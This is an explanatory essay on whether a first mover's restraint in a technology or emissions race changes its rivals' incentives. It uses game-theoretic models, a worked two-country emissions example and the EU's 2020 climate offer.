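# Whether one actor's early restraint changes its rivals' incentives in a technology race

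## How a first mover's restraint can change a rival's best choice

In a technology race, several firms or states pursue the same capability, and each expects to gain by arriving earlier or doing more than the others. Sometimes one of them shows restraint, meaning that it gives up some gain or speed it could have had. For example, a government suspends its weapons tests, a group of countries cuts emissions before its trading partners do, or a company finishes an AI model but keeps it off the market. The first mover is the competitor that chooses before its rivals and lets them see its choice, whether or not it leads in the technology. A follower chooses after seeing what the first mover did.

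People disagree about whether a first mover's restraint leads its rivals to hold back too. Supporters expect rivals to follow, either because the restraint shows that an actor can hold back without losing too much or because it eases a mutual fear. Opponents expect rivals to carry on as before, or even to speed up while they have a chance to gain ground. Either side can be right, depending on what the follower stands to gain from each of its options once the first mover has held back. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on other people's choices, offers a compact way to compare those gains.

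### Three followers who see the same restraint

In a sequential game, the players who move later know what the earlier ones did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* gives the example of two businesses planning marketing campaigns. Even if one settles its plan months before the other, they are playing a simultaneous game if neither learns of the other's plan before settling its own. By the same reasoning, a laboratory that slows down in secret has not made a first move that its rivals can respond to.

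Backward induction solves a sequential game by working back from its last decisions. *Backward Induction* (2012), a set of MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes, describes how an analyst takes one of the last decisions, finds the move with the highest payoff for the player making it, and replaces the decision with the payoffs that follow from that move. The analyst repeats this until only the opening move is left. The first player can then compare the replies that each possible action will bring. The method assumes that every player acts rationally and expects the others to do so at every later point, which is a strong assumption to make about a cabinet or a company board.

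The table shows three games in which a follower can either restrain itself or race. It gives the follower's payoffs after the first mover has restrained itself and after the first mover has raced. Higher payoffs are better for the follower, and a gain of 2 is twice as large as a gain of 1.

| Game | If the first mover restrained | If the first mover raced |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Restrain 3, race 4 | Restrain 0, race 1 |
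| Assurance game | Restrain 4, race 3 | Restrain 0, race 1 |
| Chicken | Restrain 3, race 4 | Restrain 1, race 0 |

The prisoner's dilemma takes its name from a story about two suspects. If one confesses and the other stays silent, the one who confessed goes free and the silent one serves ten years. If both confess, they serve five years each, and if neither does, they serve two. The suspects would face the same problem even if they weren't held in separate rooms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a version in which the second suspect sees the first stay silent. She still confesses, because confessing spares her two years in prison. The first suspect can foresee this, so he confesses too. The follower in the table faces the same choice as the second suspect. Racing gives it a payoff of 4 rather than 3 if the first mover restrained, and 1 rather than 0 if the first mover raced.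 The first mover's restraint therefore raises this follower's payoff from 1 to 4, but the follower races either way.

In the assurance game, the follower's best response, its best choice given what the other has done, is to copy the first mover. It prefers joint restraint to any other outcome and races only for fear of being left behind. Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, analyses a game of this kind in which two people choose at the same moment whether to be friendly or aggressive. Mutual friendliness pays each of them 50 and mutual aggression pays 20, yet both outcomes are stable, since a person who expects aggression does best to be aggressive. With the numbers in the table, a player who cannot see the other's choice should restrain only if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to restrain. If the first mover visibly restrains, the follower no longer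 has to guess and will restrain too.

Chicken is named after the contest in which two drivers head straight at each other and the one who swerves loses face. The follower does best by doing the opposite of the first mover, giving way to avoid a collision if the first mover races, and racing if the first mover holds back. A second game of Myerson's has the same structure. Two people stand near a valuable asset, and each must claim it or defer. Fighting over it hurts both, so each does best to claim it if the other defers and to defer otherwise.

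If the first mover's payoffs mirror the follower's, backward induction shows that restraint is its best choice in the assurance game, where restraint earns it 4 and racing earns 1. Racing is the better choice in the prisoner's dilemma, where it earns 1 and restraint earns 0, and in chicken, where it earns 4 and restraint earns 1. An actor that holds back in either of those two games must have some further reason. It may care more about the danger than its rival does, expect to meet the rival again, or have misjudged which game it is playing.

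### Strategic substitutes and complements

Most real choices are matters of degree. States choose how much to emit, and firms choose how many months to spend on testing. For such choices, economists use a distinction from *Multimarket Oligopoly* (Bulow, Geanakoplos and Klemperer, 1985), a paper about firms that compete in more than one market. When one firm competes more aggressively, by cutting its price or raising its output, it can change its competitor's marginal profit from aggressive play. This is the extra profit the competitor would make by being slightly more aggressive itself. If that marginal profit falls, the firms' choices are strategic substitutes. If it rises, they are strategic complements. When one actor shows more restraint, its rival's best response is therefore less restraint if their choices are substitutes, and more restraint if they are complements.

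The table illustrates this with the follower's net gain from restraint, which is its payoff for restraint minus its payoff for racing. In the assurance game, the first mover's restraint raises that gain from −1 to +1, so the choices are complements. In chicken, it lowers the gain from +1 to −1, so they are substitutes. In the prisoner's dilemma, the gain is −1 whether or not the first mover shows restraint.

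That last result depends on the numbers. The Stanford Encyclopedia's version of the dilemma has 2 where the table has 1 for the outcome when both suspects confess. If its figures are read as amounts (the Encyclopedia itself uses them only to rank outcomes), the second suspect loses 2 by staying silent when her partner has confessed and 1 when he has not. His silence halves what she gains by confessing, but she still confesses. A first mover's restraint can therefore strengthen a rival's incentive to show restraint without changing the rival's choice, although a smaller additional incentive from elsewhere would then be enough to change it.

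In a standard two-firm model presented by MIT OpenCourseWare, a leader picks its output first, and a follower sees that figure and picks its own. The market price is 1 minus the two outputs added together, and every unit costs *c* to make. If the leader produces *q*₁, the follower earns most by producing (1 − *q*₁ − *c*)/2. When *c* is 0.2 and the leader produces 0.4, the follower produces 0.2. If the leader cuts back to 0.3, the follower expands to 0.25, so total output falls by only 0.05. The offset, meaning the share of a first mover's restraint that rivals cancel by their response, is 50 per cent here. Restraint therefore still has an effect when the actions are substitutes, but a smaller one, and evidence is needed to determine how much smaller.

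The kind of activity also doesn't determine which case applies. The 1983 working-paper version of *Multimarket Oligopoly* shows that price competition and quantity competition can each produce either case, depending on how buyers' demand responds to price. Knowing that something is an arms race or a market race is therefore not enough to predict how a competitor will respond when one side slows down.

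### Five routes from one actor's restraint to another's choice

A first mover's restraint can change a follower's choice only if it changes the follower's payoffs. The five main factors it might act through are the remaining marginal harm, the distance between competitors, what the follower gives up by holding back, what the follower learns, and reciprocity.

In some races, all the competitors share the damage. If each extra unit of a pollutant does more damage than the one before, a first mover that emits less also makes the follower's next unit less damaging, so the follower has less reason to cut. This is the usual reason that followers offset a first mover's cuts in models of emissions. Accidents can have the opposite effect. Suppose that two developers each have an even chance of causing a disaster if they are careless, independently of each other, and no chance if they are careful.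 If the first is careless, care by the second lowers the overall risk from 75 to 50 per cent. If the first is careful, care by the second lowers it from 50 per cent to zero. The first developer's care therefore doubles the value of the second's, which makes their restraint complements.

When arriving first brings a prize, the distance between competitors affects how they respond to restraint. The first to show restraint may be the front-runner, meaning the actor ahead in technical progress, or a laggard, and the same restraint can have opposite effects in the two cases. If the front-runner slows down, the laggard gets closer and may decide to race for a prize that had looked out of reach. A laggard that slows down gives the front-runner more room to be cautious or to extend its lead. Formal models of risky races address how large a lead must be before the front-runner becomes more cautious.

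A first mover's restraint also changes how much it costs others to hold back. An early buyer of a clean technology may help bring its price down, and a company that designs and debugs a safety test spares the next company that work. When the first mover's action lowers the follower's cost of restraint, the effect is a spillover. It can reach a rival that has no goodwill and has promised nothing. But restraint can also raise the follower's cost. In the two-firm model, the output that the leader withholds pushes up the price, so the follower gives up more revenue for each unit it declines to make.

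A first mover often knows things that its rivals do not, such as how its latest tests went, and its conduct may reveal them. Schelling (1980), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, a book on bargaining and deterrence first published in 1960, explains why conduct can be more convincing than speech. A speaker may give up little by talking, while a move may bring visible losses and risks or close off later choices. One of his examples is a prisoner under torture who does not know the secret his captors want and cannot convince them of that. A developer that merely announces that its technology is dangerous has a milder version of this problem, since rivals may suspect that it wants them to slow down. If it gives up revenue because of the danger, that can serve as a signal, a costly act from which others infer what the actor knows.

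Schelling grants that moves can be ambiguous or deliberately deceptive, so rivals may draw different conclusions from a laboratory's pause. If they conclude that the danger is real, that clearly favours restraint. But they may also conclude that the laboratory has run into technical trouble and become easier to overtake, or that it has found something powerful enough to be worth having, and neither of these conclusions clearly favours restraint.

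Reciprocity can come from self-interest or from sentiment. The self-interested kind needs repeated play because, as Ohnishi (2011) notes of competing firms, the others can then answer a defection in one round by defecting in the next. If the prisoner's dilemma in the table is repeated with no known end, a follower that races after the first mover shows restraint gets 4 in that round instead of 3. If the first mover then races in every later round, the follower gets 1 in each of them instead of 3. The follower gains 1 once and loses 2 in every round after that, so restraint is the better choice if it values each round at more than a third of the one before. This no longer holds when the players know which round is the last. Nobody can punish racing in that round, so a selfish follower races, and by backward induction the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. A race that ends when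 somebody reaches a decisive technology may be close to that case.

Sentiment can change a rival's best choice even in a single encounter. Collins's *Sequential games* describes the trust game, in which a sender can pass money to a receiver, the amount triples on the way, and the receiver decides how much to return. If each starts with $10, the sender passes $5, and the receiver returns $7.50, both gain: the sender ends with $12.50 and the receiver with $17.50. A receiver who cares only about money returns nothing, and a sender who foresees this sends nothing. But people may also dislike unequal outcomes. Suppose the follower in the prisoner's dilemma feels a loss equal to some fraction of the gap between its own payoff and the first mover's. Racing against restraint gives it 4 and the first mover 0, a gap of 4, while joint restraint leaves no gap. If the fraction is above one quarter, the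 follower's best response to restraint is restraint, and the dilemma becomes an assurance game. Experiments can measure whether people behave this way and how many do, but it is harder to establish whether governments and companies do.

### Restraint with conditions attached

Restraint is unconditional if it continues whatever rivals do, and conditional if it starts, continues or grows only when they act likewise. Schelling similarly distinguishes an ordinary commitment, which fixes what an actor will do, from a threat, which fixes how it will react. A first mover that sets conditions therefore needs another turn. It holds back, watches what the follower does, and then either continues to hold back or stops.

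The advantage of attaching conditions to restraint follows from a principle in Myerson's *Problems of Credible Strategic Conditionality in Deterrence* (2018). Myerson argues that a threat deters in proportion to the probability that it will be carried out after bad behaviour minus the probability that it will be carried out after good behaviour. Someone who expects to be punished either way has no reason to behave well. The same reasoning applies to rewards, and a first mover's restraint is a reward to its rival.

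Suppose that the payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma arrive only after the first mover has reacted. Let *p* be the follower's estimate of the chance that the first mover keeps restraining if the follower restrains, and *q* its estimate of that chance if the follower races. Restraint is worth 3*p* to the follower and racing is worth 1 + 3*q*, so restraint is better when *p* − *q* is greater than one third. If the follower is certain that the first mover will hold back whatever happens, *p* and *q* are both 1, and the first mover's restraint adds no incentive to restrain, just as if the first mover were certain to race. If *p* is 0.9 and *q* is 0.4, restraint is better for the follower, by 2.7 to 2.2. If the follower comes to think that the first mover is too principled or too invested to resume racing, and *q* rises to 0.7, racing is better, by 3.1 to 2.7.

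This works only if the follower can see the first mover's restraint and the first mover can see whether the follower has matched it. If the first mover is certain to keep restraining itself when the follower does, but catches secret racing only a quarter of the time, *q* is 0.75 and the incentive is too weak.

The follower must believe both the first mover's promise to keep holding back if the follower does and its threat to race if the follower races. In a prisoner's dilemma with symmetric payoffs, the threat is easy to believe, since a first mover whose rival is racing gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. The promise is harder to believe, because once the follower holds back, the first mover could get 4 by racing and only 3 by keeping its word. In chicken the threat is doubtful too, because the worst outcome for both is when both race. Myerson, who writes about states, expects powerful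 ones to have more trouble making the promise believable than the threat, because others suspect that they will use their strength whenever it suits them. A front-runner in a technology race may well face the same suspicion.

An actor usually makes a commitment credible by giving something up. Collins, in *Strategic moves and commitment*, requires a commitment to be observable and irreversible, and gives the example of a driver in a game of chicken who removes the steering wheel. A first mover whose restraint is conditional has to remain able to resume, so it must instead commit to the rule that links its conduct to the follower's. According to Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, states can make such rules believable by reducing their own freedom of action, changing their future payoffs, or manipulating risk. Schelling shows that a finite penalty for breaking a promise is enough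 if it exceeds the temptation to break it. In the prisoner's dilemma above, that temptation is worth 1, so any larger penalty will do. Damage to the first mover's reputation can serve as the penalty if someone whose opinion matters to it is tracking its conduct. Myerson adds that actors can build confidence in large promises by first exchanging small ones.

The condition is also hard to word. Myerson warns that a rival may find a way to satisfy an exact condition while doing something just as harmful, and he prefers general principles that independent observers interpret. But a follower may then be unsure what would count as matching the first mover, or may doubt that the first mover will ever admit that the follower has matched it.

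Unconditional restraint can still be useful. In an assurance game, seeing it is enough to make restraint the follower's best choice too. Any cheaper technology or evidence of danger it produces also reaches rivals, whether or not the restraint is conditional. But it doesn't penalize rivals who take advantage of it.

### Telling a response from a coincidence

Reciprocation means restraint by a follower that would not have happened without the first mover's restraint. Judging whether it occurred therefore requires estimating what the follower would otherwise have done, as well as showing that it held back after the first mover did. The follower might have held back anyway, because its product was not ready or its own voters wanted it to. Both actors may also have responded to a common shock, an event such as an accident or a new law that affects several competitors at once, and this can look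 like reciprocation.

Suppose two drug companies halt trials of similar compounds in the same month. If a patient in a third company's trial died the week before, the death could explain both halts without either company having influenced the other. If documents show that the second company decided to stop before it heard about the first, the first halt didn't prompt that decision. If other companies that knew of the death but not of the first halt also stopped, the death looks like a sufficient cause. But if the second company told its staff that it would resume as soon as the first one did, that suggests the first company influenced it. A joint resumption would be weaker evidence of influence, since both companies might resume once the cause of death was clear.

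It is just as easy to underestimate the effect of restraint. A follower that keeps its old pace may seem unaffected, when it would have sped up without the first mover's restraint. A follower that accelerates may have planned to do so all along, in which case its acceleration is no evidence that it was offsetting the restraint. A follower may also respond to the first mover even when a common shock affects both. If the death would have led the second company to halt eventually, but the first company's example led it to halt three weeks sooner, the first mover's restraint accounts for those three weeks.

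## A two-country emissions game

A gas that spreads evenly through the atmosphere does the same damage whichever country emits it, so a country that cuts its emissions pays for the whole cut but shares the benefit with everyone else. Some environmental groups urge their governments to cut anyway, hoping that others will follow. *Global environmental problems* (Hoel 1991) shows that if the other countries consider only their own costs and benefits, total emissions fall by less than the first mover's cut, and may even rise. Hoel doubted that it was sensible for such groups to press for unilateral cuts, according to *Unilateral actions* (Brandt 2003), a working paper that builds on Hoel's model.

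In Hoel's model, each country benefits from the total reduction in emissions but pays only for its own. Each further unit of reduction brings less benefit than the one before and costs more. *Leadership and International Climate Cooperation* (Schwerhoff, 2013) surveys ways an early cut might do better than Hoel expected. It points out that governments in the model follow their own country's interest, have complete information, and learn nothing from one another's policies. *International Pollution Problems* (Zagonari, 1998) also describes the framework as static. It has no later rounds in which one country could reward or punish what another did.

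Under these assumptions, no country has a reason to cut emissions further than its own interest requires. Hoel adds a reason by having the first mover act as if each unit it cut brought it an extra benefit, *h*. This term represents motives outside the ordinary costs and benefits, and the country doesn't choose its value.

### How the follower cancels half the cut

The numbers in this example are constructed and do not come from Hoel. Each country's payoff is 3*e* − ½*e*² − ½*E*², where *e* is its own emissions and *E* is the total. The first two terms are its gain from emitting, for instance through cheap energy, and the last is the damage it suffers. Its marginal gain from emitting is 3 − *e* and its marginal damage is *E*, so each additional unit does more damage when the total is higher.

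Country 2 does best to emit until its marginal benefit, 3 − *e*₂, equals its marginal damage, *e*₁ + *e*₂, so its best response is *e*₂ = (3 − *e*₁)/2. For every unit that country 1 cuts, country 2 emits half a unit more, which makes their cuts strategic substitutes.

| Situation | Emissions of country 1 | Emissions of country 2 | Total | Payoff of country 1 | Payoff of country 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
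| No cooperation | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Best joint outcome | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Country 1 cuts alone | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 0 | 1.26 |
| Selfish first mover | 1.8 | 0.6 | 2.4 | 0.9 | −1.26 |

Without cooperation each country emits 1, the only pair of choices at which each is responding as well as it can to the other. To reach the best joint outcome, the countries must count the damage each unit does to both of them, so the marginal gain must equal 2*E* instead of *E*. With equal emissions that means 3 − *e* = 4*e*, so each country emits 0.6.

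Suppose that country 1 cuts its emissions to 0.6 by itself. In Hoel's terms, this is what it would do if *h* were 0.6. Country 2 responds by raising its emissions to 1.2, which offsets half of the cut, so total emissions fall by 0.2 instead of 0.4. Country 1's payoff drops from 0.5 to zero, while country 2's rises from 0.5 to 1.26. Their combined payoff rises by 0.26, which is less than country 2's own gain of 0.76.

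Most of country 1's loss comes from country 2's response. Had country 2 kept its emissions at 1, country 1 would have ended with 0.34 and country 2 with 1.22. By emitting more, country 2 gains only 0.04 and lowers country 1's payoff by a further 0.34. The offset in this example is large, but any inducement worth more than 0.04 to country 2, such as a modest trade concession or the wish to avoid criticism, would be enough to keep it at its old level.

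### What a selfish first mover would do

A first mover that cares only about its own payoff would do the opposite. It knows that country 2 will emit (3 − *e*₁)/2, which makes the total (3 + *e*₁)/2. Given that response, its payoff is highest at *e*₁ = 1.8. Country 2 then cuts back to 0.6 to limit the damage to itself. Country 1 gets 0.9, as much as under full cooperation, and country 2 gets −1.26. Total emissions rise from 2 to 2.4. Moving first is therefore valuable in this game only to a country willing to emit more.

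Schwerhoff describes a similar result that Hal Varian published in 1994. When people contribute in turn to something that benefits them all, the one who values it most may move first, commit to giving little, and leave the rest to the others. Schwerhoff doubts that this applies to climate policy, since it requires a first mover that can contribute only once, and nations can't bind themselves that firmly. The example supports his doubt, because once country 2 has cut to 0.6, country 1 would want to cut from 1.8 to 1.2. If country 2 foresees this, it has no reason to go as low as 0.6.

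Restraint has the same weakness. After country 1 has cut its emissions to 0.6 and country 2 has raised its own to 1.2, country 1 would do better at 0.9. If both could keep adjusting in their own interest, they would gradually return to 1 each. Country 1's restraint lasts only while the motive behind *h* does, or while something such as a law or a closed power station prevents it from raising its emissions again.

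### How the size of the offset depends on damage

The offset depends on how fast marginal damage rises as total emissions rise and how fast a country's marginal gain falls as it emits more. It equals the first rate divided by the sum of the two. In the example both rates are 1, so the offset is a half. If marginal damage rose three times as fast, the offset would be three quarters. In Brandt's general version of the formula, a single follower always cancels some of the cut but never all of it, provided both rates are positive.

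The offset grows with the number of countries that respond. If nine countries with the payoff function in the example respond to country 1 and to one another, they together cancel 90 per cent of its cut, so total emissions still fall by 10 per cent of the cut. But Auerswald, Konrad and Thum (2011), in *Uncertain climate results and a rational climate policy*, argue that unilateral action can raise global emissions when decision-makers dislike risk and future damage is uncertain. They recommend that countries concentrate on adapting to climate change instead.

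At the other extreme, the offset vanishes when damage is linear, meaning that each unit does the same harm however much the world already emits. If damage in the example is 2*E* instead of ½*E*², country 2 emits until 3 − *e*₂ = 2, so it emits 1 whatever country 1 does. Country 1's cut to 0.6 then lowers the total by the full 0.4. Country 1 still loses by the cut, because it gives up 0.88 of gains from emitting to avoid 0.80 of damage. Anyone predicting a large offset must therefore show that one country's cut makes another's emissions noticeably less harmful at the margin, not just that both countries suffer from the same pollutant.

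### Cutting before a negotiation

Hoel's second result is that a country that cuts emissions before negotiating can lead the other to refuse a treaty it would otherwise have accepted. What each country accepts depends on what it would get if the talks failed, and an early cut changes that. If neither country in the example has cut in advance, each gets a payoff of 0.5 without a treaty, so both gain from one that limits each country's emissions to 0.6 and gives each a payoff of 0.9. If country 1 has already bound itself to 0.6, country 2 gets 1.26 without a treaty. It therefore refuses the same treaty, which would give it only 0.9. If equal limits are the only terms on offer, total emissions stay at 1.8 instead of falling to 1.2.

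In more flexible talks, the two countries can still find terms that both prefer to failure. A standard prediction is the Nash bargaining solution, the agreement that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains over what they would get without one. Under this solution, after country 1's early cut, country 1 emits about 0.34 and country 2 about 0.85, for a total of 1.19, almost the same as before. Country 1 gets a payoff of 0.26, when it could have had 0.9 by negotiating before the cut.

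An early cut can raise total emissions when the countries differ. Suppose that country 1's payoff is 7*e* − 2.5*e*² − ½*E*². It still emits 1 without cooperation, but its loss from each further cut now grows five times as fast. If it negotiates without cutting first, the Nash bargaining solution has it emit 0.74 and country 2 emit 0.64, a total of 1.38. If it commits to 0.6 beforehand, the agreement has it emit 0.50 and country 2 emit 0.92, a total of 1.42. The early cut weakens country 1's bargaining position, so country 2 can cut less and have country 1 cut more. But country 1 would lose so much from extra cuts that its emissions fall by less than country 2's rise.

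This argument assumes that country 1 would keep its early cut if the talks collapsed. If country 2 expected country 1 to go back to emitting 1, the talks would start from 0.5 each, as before. The argument also assumes that the countries can't pay each other. If they could, they would choose the emissions that gave them the largest joint payoff and divide it with money. In the original example, each would emit 0.6 whether or not country 1 cut early. The early cut would only change who pays. If the countries split the gain from agreement equally, country 1 would owe country 2 a payment worth 0.63 because it had cut early.

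Negotiations can also fail because the parties don't know each other's costs and one of them asks for too much. Konrad and Thum (2014), in *Climate Policy Negotiations with Incomplete Information*, found that when abatement costs are uncertain, a prior commitment to large cuts reduces what is left to gain from global cooperation, which makes an efficient agreement less likely. In the example, a full agreement adds 0.8 to the countries' joint payoff if neither has cut, but only 0.54 if country 1 has already gone to 0.6. With less to divide, a demand that misjudges the other side's costs is more likely to leave that side with nothing to gain.

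Private information doesn't always count against early commitment, though. Helm and Wirl (2016), in *Climate Policies with Private Information*, analysed a setting in which one country, the principal, designs and offers a contract without knowing how much the other country would pay to protect the climate. Their conclusions were more favourable to unilateral action than those of studies that leave out such uncertainty. In an earlier working-paper version, where the cost of cutting emissions is also private information, they found that this setting can give the principal a reason to act before the contract negotiations and can lead it to accept higher marginal abatement costs for itself in the contract. So the effect of an early commitment on later talks depends on what the countries know and how they negotiate, particularly on who makes the offers.

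### Cuts that reveal something

Unlike Hoel's model, the one in *Unilateral actions as signals of high damage costs* (Brandt and Nannerup, 2013) lets countries draw conclusions from one another's actions. Each country knows whether pollution does it high or low damage, while the others can only put a probability on it. There are two periods, one before an agreement and one under it. A country's emissions in the first period influence what the others believe about its damage, and those beliefs influence the limits that the agreement sets.

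A country that suffers high damage may then cut more deeply in the first period than it would if no talks were coming. The cut is a credible signal only if it is so deep that a country with low damage would not find it worth copying. If the others believe the signal, they take the problem more seriously and accept lower limits for themselves. Total emissions then fall, the opposite of Hoel's pessimistic case.

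Much of this comes from Brandt and Nannerup's assumptions about the treaty. They assume that every country knows the rules of the negotiation in advance, that the limits for all countries tighten when the others think one of them suffers high damage, and that everyone complies. Even under these assumptions, a country might not want others to think it suffers high damage, because that belief tightens its own limit too. If the tighter limit costs it more than it gains from the others' cuts, it would rather appear to suffer low damage. Brandt and Nannerup say that it is impossible to tell which effect is larger without specifying the agreement and the bargaining that produces it. Because they want to explain early cuts, they set aside the case in which a country prefers to appear to suffer low damage.

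Without the coming treaty, the same signal could backfire. If damage differs from country to country, country 2 learns from a deep cut by country 1 that country 1 has strong reasons to keep its emissions low, but learns nothing about its own danger. Country 2's best response to low emissions elsewhere is to emit more.

The outcome changes if the news concerns both countries. One mechanism Schwerhoff lists is that others may read a leader's action as evidence of how much the objective is worth. In the example, let the damage term be ½*kE*², with *k* initially equal to 1. If country 1's cut to 0.6 convinces country 2 that *k* is 1.5 for both of them, country 2 cuts its emissions to 0.84 instead of raising them to 1.2. Its emissions stay the same if its estimate of *k* rises to 1.25. If the estimate rises by less than that, country 2 still emits more than before, because the evidence of greater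 damage is too weak to outweigh the relief from country 1's cut.

Brandt's own model in *Unilateral actions* applies this reasoning to costs. When costs in different countries are unrelated, a government that discovers a cheap way to cut emissions has an incentive to hide it, since others would expect it to cut more and would do less themselves. But when costs are correlated, the discovery benefits everyone, because a large cut shows others that they could cut cheaply too, and they respond by cutting more. In the example, a country with cheaper abatement gives up less when it stops emitting. If country 1's cut reveals that the 3 in both countries' payoffs is actually 2.4, country 2's best response becomes (2.4 − 0.6)/2, or 0.9, so it cuts its emissions too.

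In the main version of this model, costs are the same in every country. A government can pay a fixed price to learn them fully and privately, but others can't verify what it says about them, so it can convince them only by making a cut. Brandt finds that early cuts become less likely as the correlation between countries' costs weakens or as the government's information gets worse. He also identifies a problem for the first mover similar to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be the one who has most overestimated the object's value. If several governments are considering an early cut, the one that goes ahead is likely to be the one that expects the strongest response from others. It is therefore likely to be disappointed, even if governments on average judge the response correctly.

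### Cheaper technology

A first mover can lower other countries' costs as well as reveal them. In *Unilateral Emission Reductions and Cross-Country Technology Spillovers* (2004), Golombek and Hoel revisited the problem that Hoel had studied alone. They observed that analyses of unilateral cuts usually take each country's technology as given, although climate policy affects which technologies firms develop. They showed that if stricter policy produces better technology that then spreads abroad, a cut in one country no longer clearly raises emissions in others, and in some cases lowers them.

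Suppose the spillover lowers country 2's marginal gain from emitting by *s* for each unit that country 1 cuts, because clean alternatives have become cheaper. If country 1 cuts by 0.4, the lower total reduces the marginal harm from country 2's emissions by 0.4, and the better technology reduces their marginal benefit by 0.4*s*. Country 2 therefore cuts only if *s* is greater than 1. If *s* is 0.5, country 2's emissions rise to 1.1, which offsets 25 per cent of country 1's cut instead of 50. If *s* is 1, they do not change. If *s* is 2, they fall to 0.8, and country 1's payoff rises from 0.5 to 0.64, so country 1 gains from the cut without any appeal to *h*.

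The mechanism works only if the restraint produces something others can use. A country that meets its target by inventing a cheaper battery creates a spillover, but closing factories to meet it may not. Schwerhoff counts more than technology as a spillover. Followers can also copy policies that have worked and learn from the leader's experience what a policy costs, which makes adopting one less risky.

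### When the countries trade

In the example, the countries affect each other only through the atmosphere. *Free trade and global warming* (Copeland and Taylor, 2005) connects them through markets as well. The model has many countries and two goods, a dirty one and a clean one that causes less pollution to produce. Governments issue emission permits in the interest of their citizens, who want a cleaner environment as they grow richer. Without trade, the model reproduces Hoel's first result, that other countries emit more when one cuts but total emissions still fall.

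With trade, a cut by a large group of countries makes the dirty good scarcer and raises its world price. Copeland and Taylor divide another country's response into three effects:

- **Free riding** is the response in the two-country example, and it disappears if marginal damage is constant.
- **Substitution** works in two directions. The higher price makes it more profitable to produce the dirty good, which raises emissions. Economists call this carbon leakage. But consumers now find a clean environment cheap compared with the dirty good and want more of it, which lowers emissions. Leakage is the stronger of the two wherever a country produces the dirty good.
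- **The income effect** depends on what a country sells. An exporter of the dirty good grows richer when its price rises, and its citizens use some of the gain to buy a cleaner environment through stricter policy. An importer grows poorer and tends to relax its policy.

A rise in the price of the dirty good can lead a country to issue either more or fewer emission permits. Suppose a country makes only the dirty good, exports 60 per cent of its output and consumes the other 40 per cent, and that marginal damage is constant, so there is no free riding. If the good's price rises by 1 per cent, a permit is worth 1 per cent more to the country's firms, and the country's real income rises by 0.6 per cent. If people's valuation of a clean environment rises 1.5 times as fast as real income, it rises by 0.9 per cent. The higher price level adds another 0.4 per cent in money terms, for a total of 1.3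 per cent. This exceeds the rise in the value of a permit, so the government issues fewer permits. If the valuation rose only half as fast as real income, the total would be 0.7 per cent and the government would issue more.

In general, such an exporter responds to the first movers' cuts by cutting its own emissions if its people's valuation of the environment rises more than in proportion to income. An importer that makes only the clean good has no leakage, and it cuts emissions if the valuation instead rises less than in proportion to income, because the effect of its lost income is then too small to cancel consumers' shift away from the dirty good.

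These results depend on competitive markets, countries too small to influence world prices by themselves, and governments that adjust their policies as incomes and prices change. Studies of leakage typically hold other countries' policies fixed, which rules out the income effect on policy. Copeland and Taylor do not claim to know how strong these policy responses are, but they point out that free riding is itself a policy response, so anyone who expects free riding should allow for the other responses too.

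With trade, the response to an emissions cut also depends on who cuts first. Suppose that poor countries export dirty goods, rich countries import them, and income effects are strong. If the rich countries cut first, the price of dirty goods rises, and the poor countries, now richer, cut their emissions too. If the poor countries cut first, the same price rise makes the rich countries worse off, and they emit more, which partly cancels the cut.

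## The European Union's early climate policy

The European Union (EU) moved first on climate policy, and did so long enough ago to show how other countries respond. Its early action could affect them in four ways. Before the Copenhagen summit of 2009, EU leaders promised deeper emissions cuts if other countries made comparable ones. The EU's carbon market, which opened in 2005, raised costs for European factories and so gave foreign competitors a chance to undercut them. German electricity customers paid for so many solar panels that manufacturers elsewhere expanded and prices fell. Since January 2026, the EU has also charged importers for the carbon emitted in making steel and several other goods.

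### The offer of 20 or 30 per cent

In March 2007, EU leaders committed to cutting greenhouse gas emissions to 20 per cent below their 1990 level by 2020, whatever other countries did. They also offered to raise the cut to 30 per cent if others joined in.

The European Commission's *Analysis of options to move beyond 20% greenhouse gas emission reductions* (2010) sets out the condition that leaders confirmed in December 2008. Other developed countries had to make "comparable emission reductions", and the more advanced developing countries had to contribute in line with their responsibilities and capabilities. In an earlier paper, the European Commission (2009), the EU's executive, had specified that developed countries as a group should cut emissions to 30 per cent below 1990 levels by 2020. According to Groen, Niemann and Oberthür (2012), in *The EU as a Global Leader?*, the EU wanted developing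 countries' emissions to be 15 to 30 per cent below where they would otherwise have been. It also wanted the commitments to be legally binding.

The pledges fell far short of this. edie's *EU puts cards on table in Copenhagen run-up* reported that industrialised countries' pledges before the summit added up to cuts of only 9 to 16.5 per cent. The United States proposed to cut its emissions to 17 per cent below their 2005 level, which would have returned them to roughly their 1990 level. China promised that by 2020 it would emit 40 to 45 per cent less carbon dioxide per unit of economic output than in 2005. If its economy tripled over those fifteen years, its emissions would still rise by 65 to 80 per cent.

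President Obama and the leaders of Brazil, South Africa, India and China worked out the final text, the Copenhagen Accord, without the EU. *The Copenhagen Conference* (Curtin, 2010) reports that the Commission's president learned of it from a text message. The Accord recognised the aim of keeping warming below 2°C, which the EU had favoured since 1996, but it let each country register whatever pledge it chose and made none of the pledges binding.

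In January 2010, European diplomats decided to keep the conditional offer open, EUobserver reported, although some governments wanted to drop it. Four months later, the Commission judged that the conditions were "clearly not met". The EU's official target for 2020 remained a 20 per cent cut in emissions from the 1990 level. Emissions in its 27 current member states were about 31 per cent below that level in 2020, partly because of the pandemic. The EU therefore eventually made a cut of about the size it had offered to trade, without getting anything in return.

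### Why the offer moved so little

The EU would cut emissions by 20 per cent anyway, so a country that met its condition could gain only the extra ten points, from 20 to 30 per cent below the 1990 level. In 2005 the EU produced about 13 per cent of global emissions, and its own emissions were 7 per cent below the 1990 level, so the extra ten points equalled about 1.4 per cent of world emissions. The Commission expected only about half of the extra cut to take place inside the EU, with foreign credits and unused allowances covering the rest. The United States and China were unlikely to rewrite their energy policies in return for a cut of that size.

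The extra cut was also cheap for the EU, so it was only limited evidence of the EU's determination. In 2010 the Commission estimated the additional cost at €33 billion in 2020, or 0.2 per cent of GDP. The recession had reduced the estimated cost of the 20 per cent target from at least €70 billion to €48 billion a year, and emissions in 2009 were already about 14 per cent below their 1990 level.

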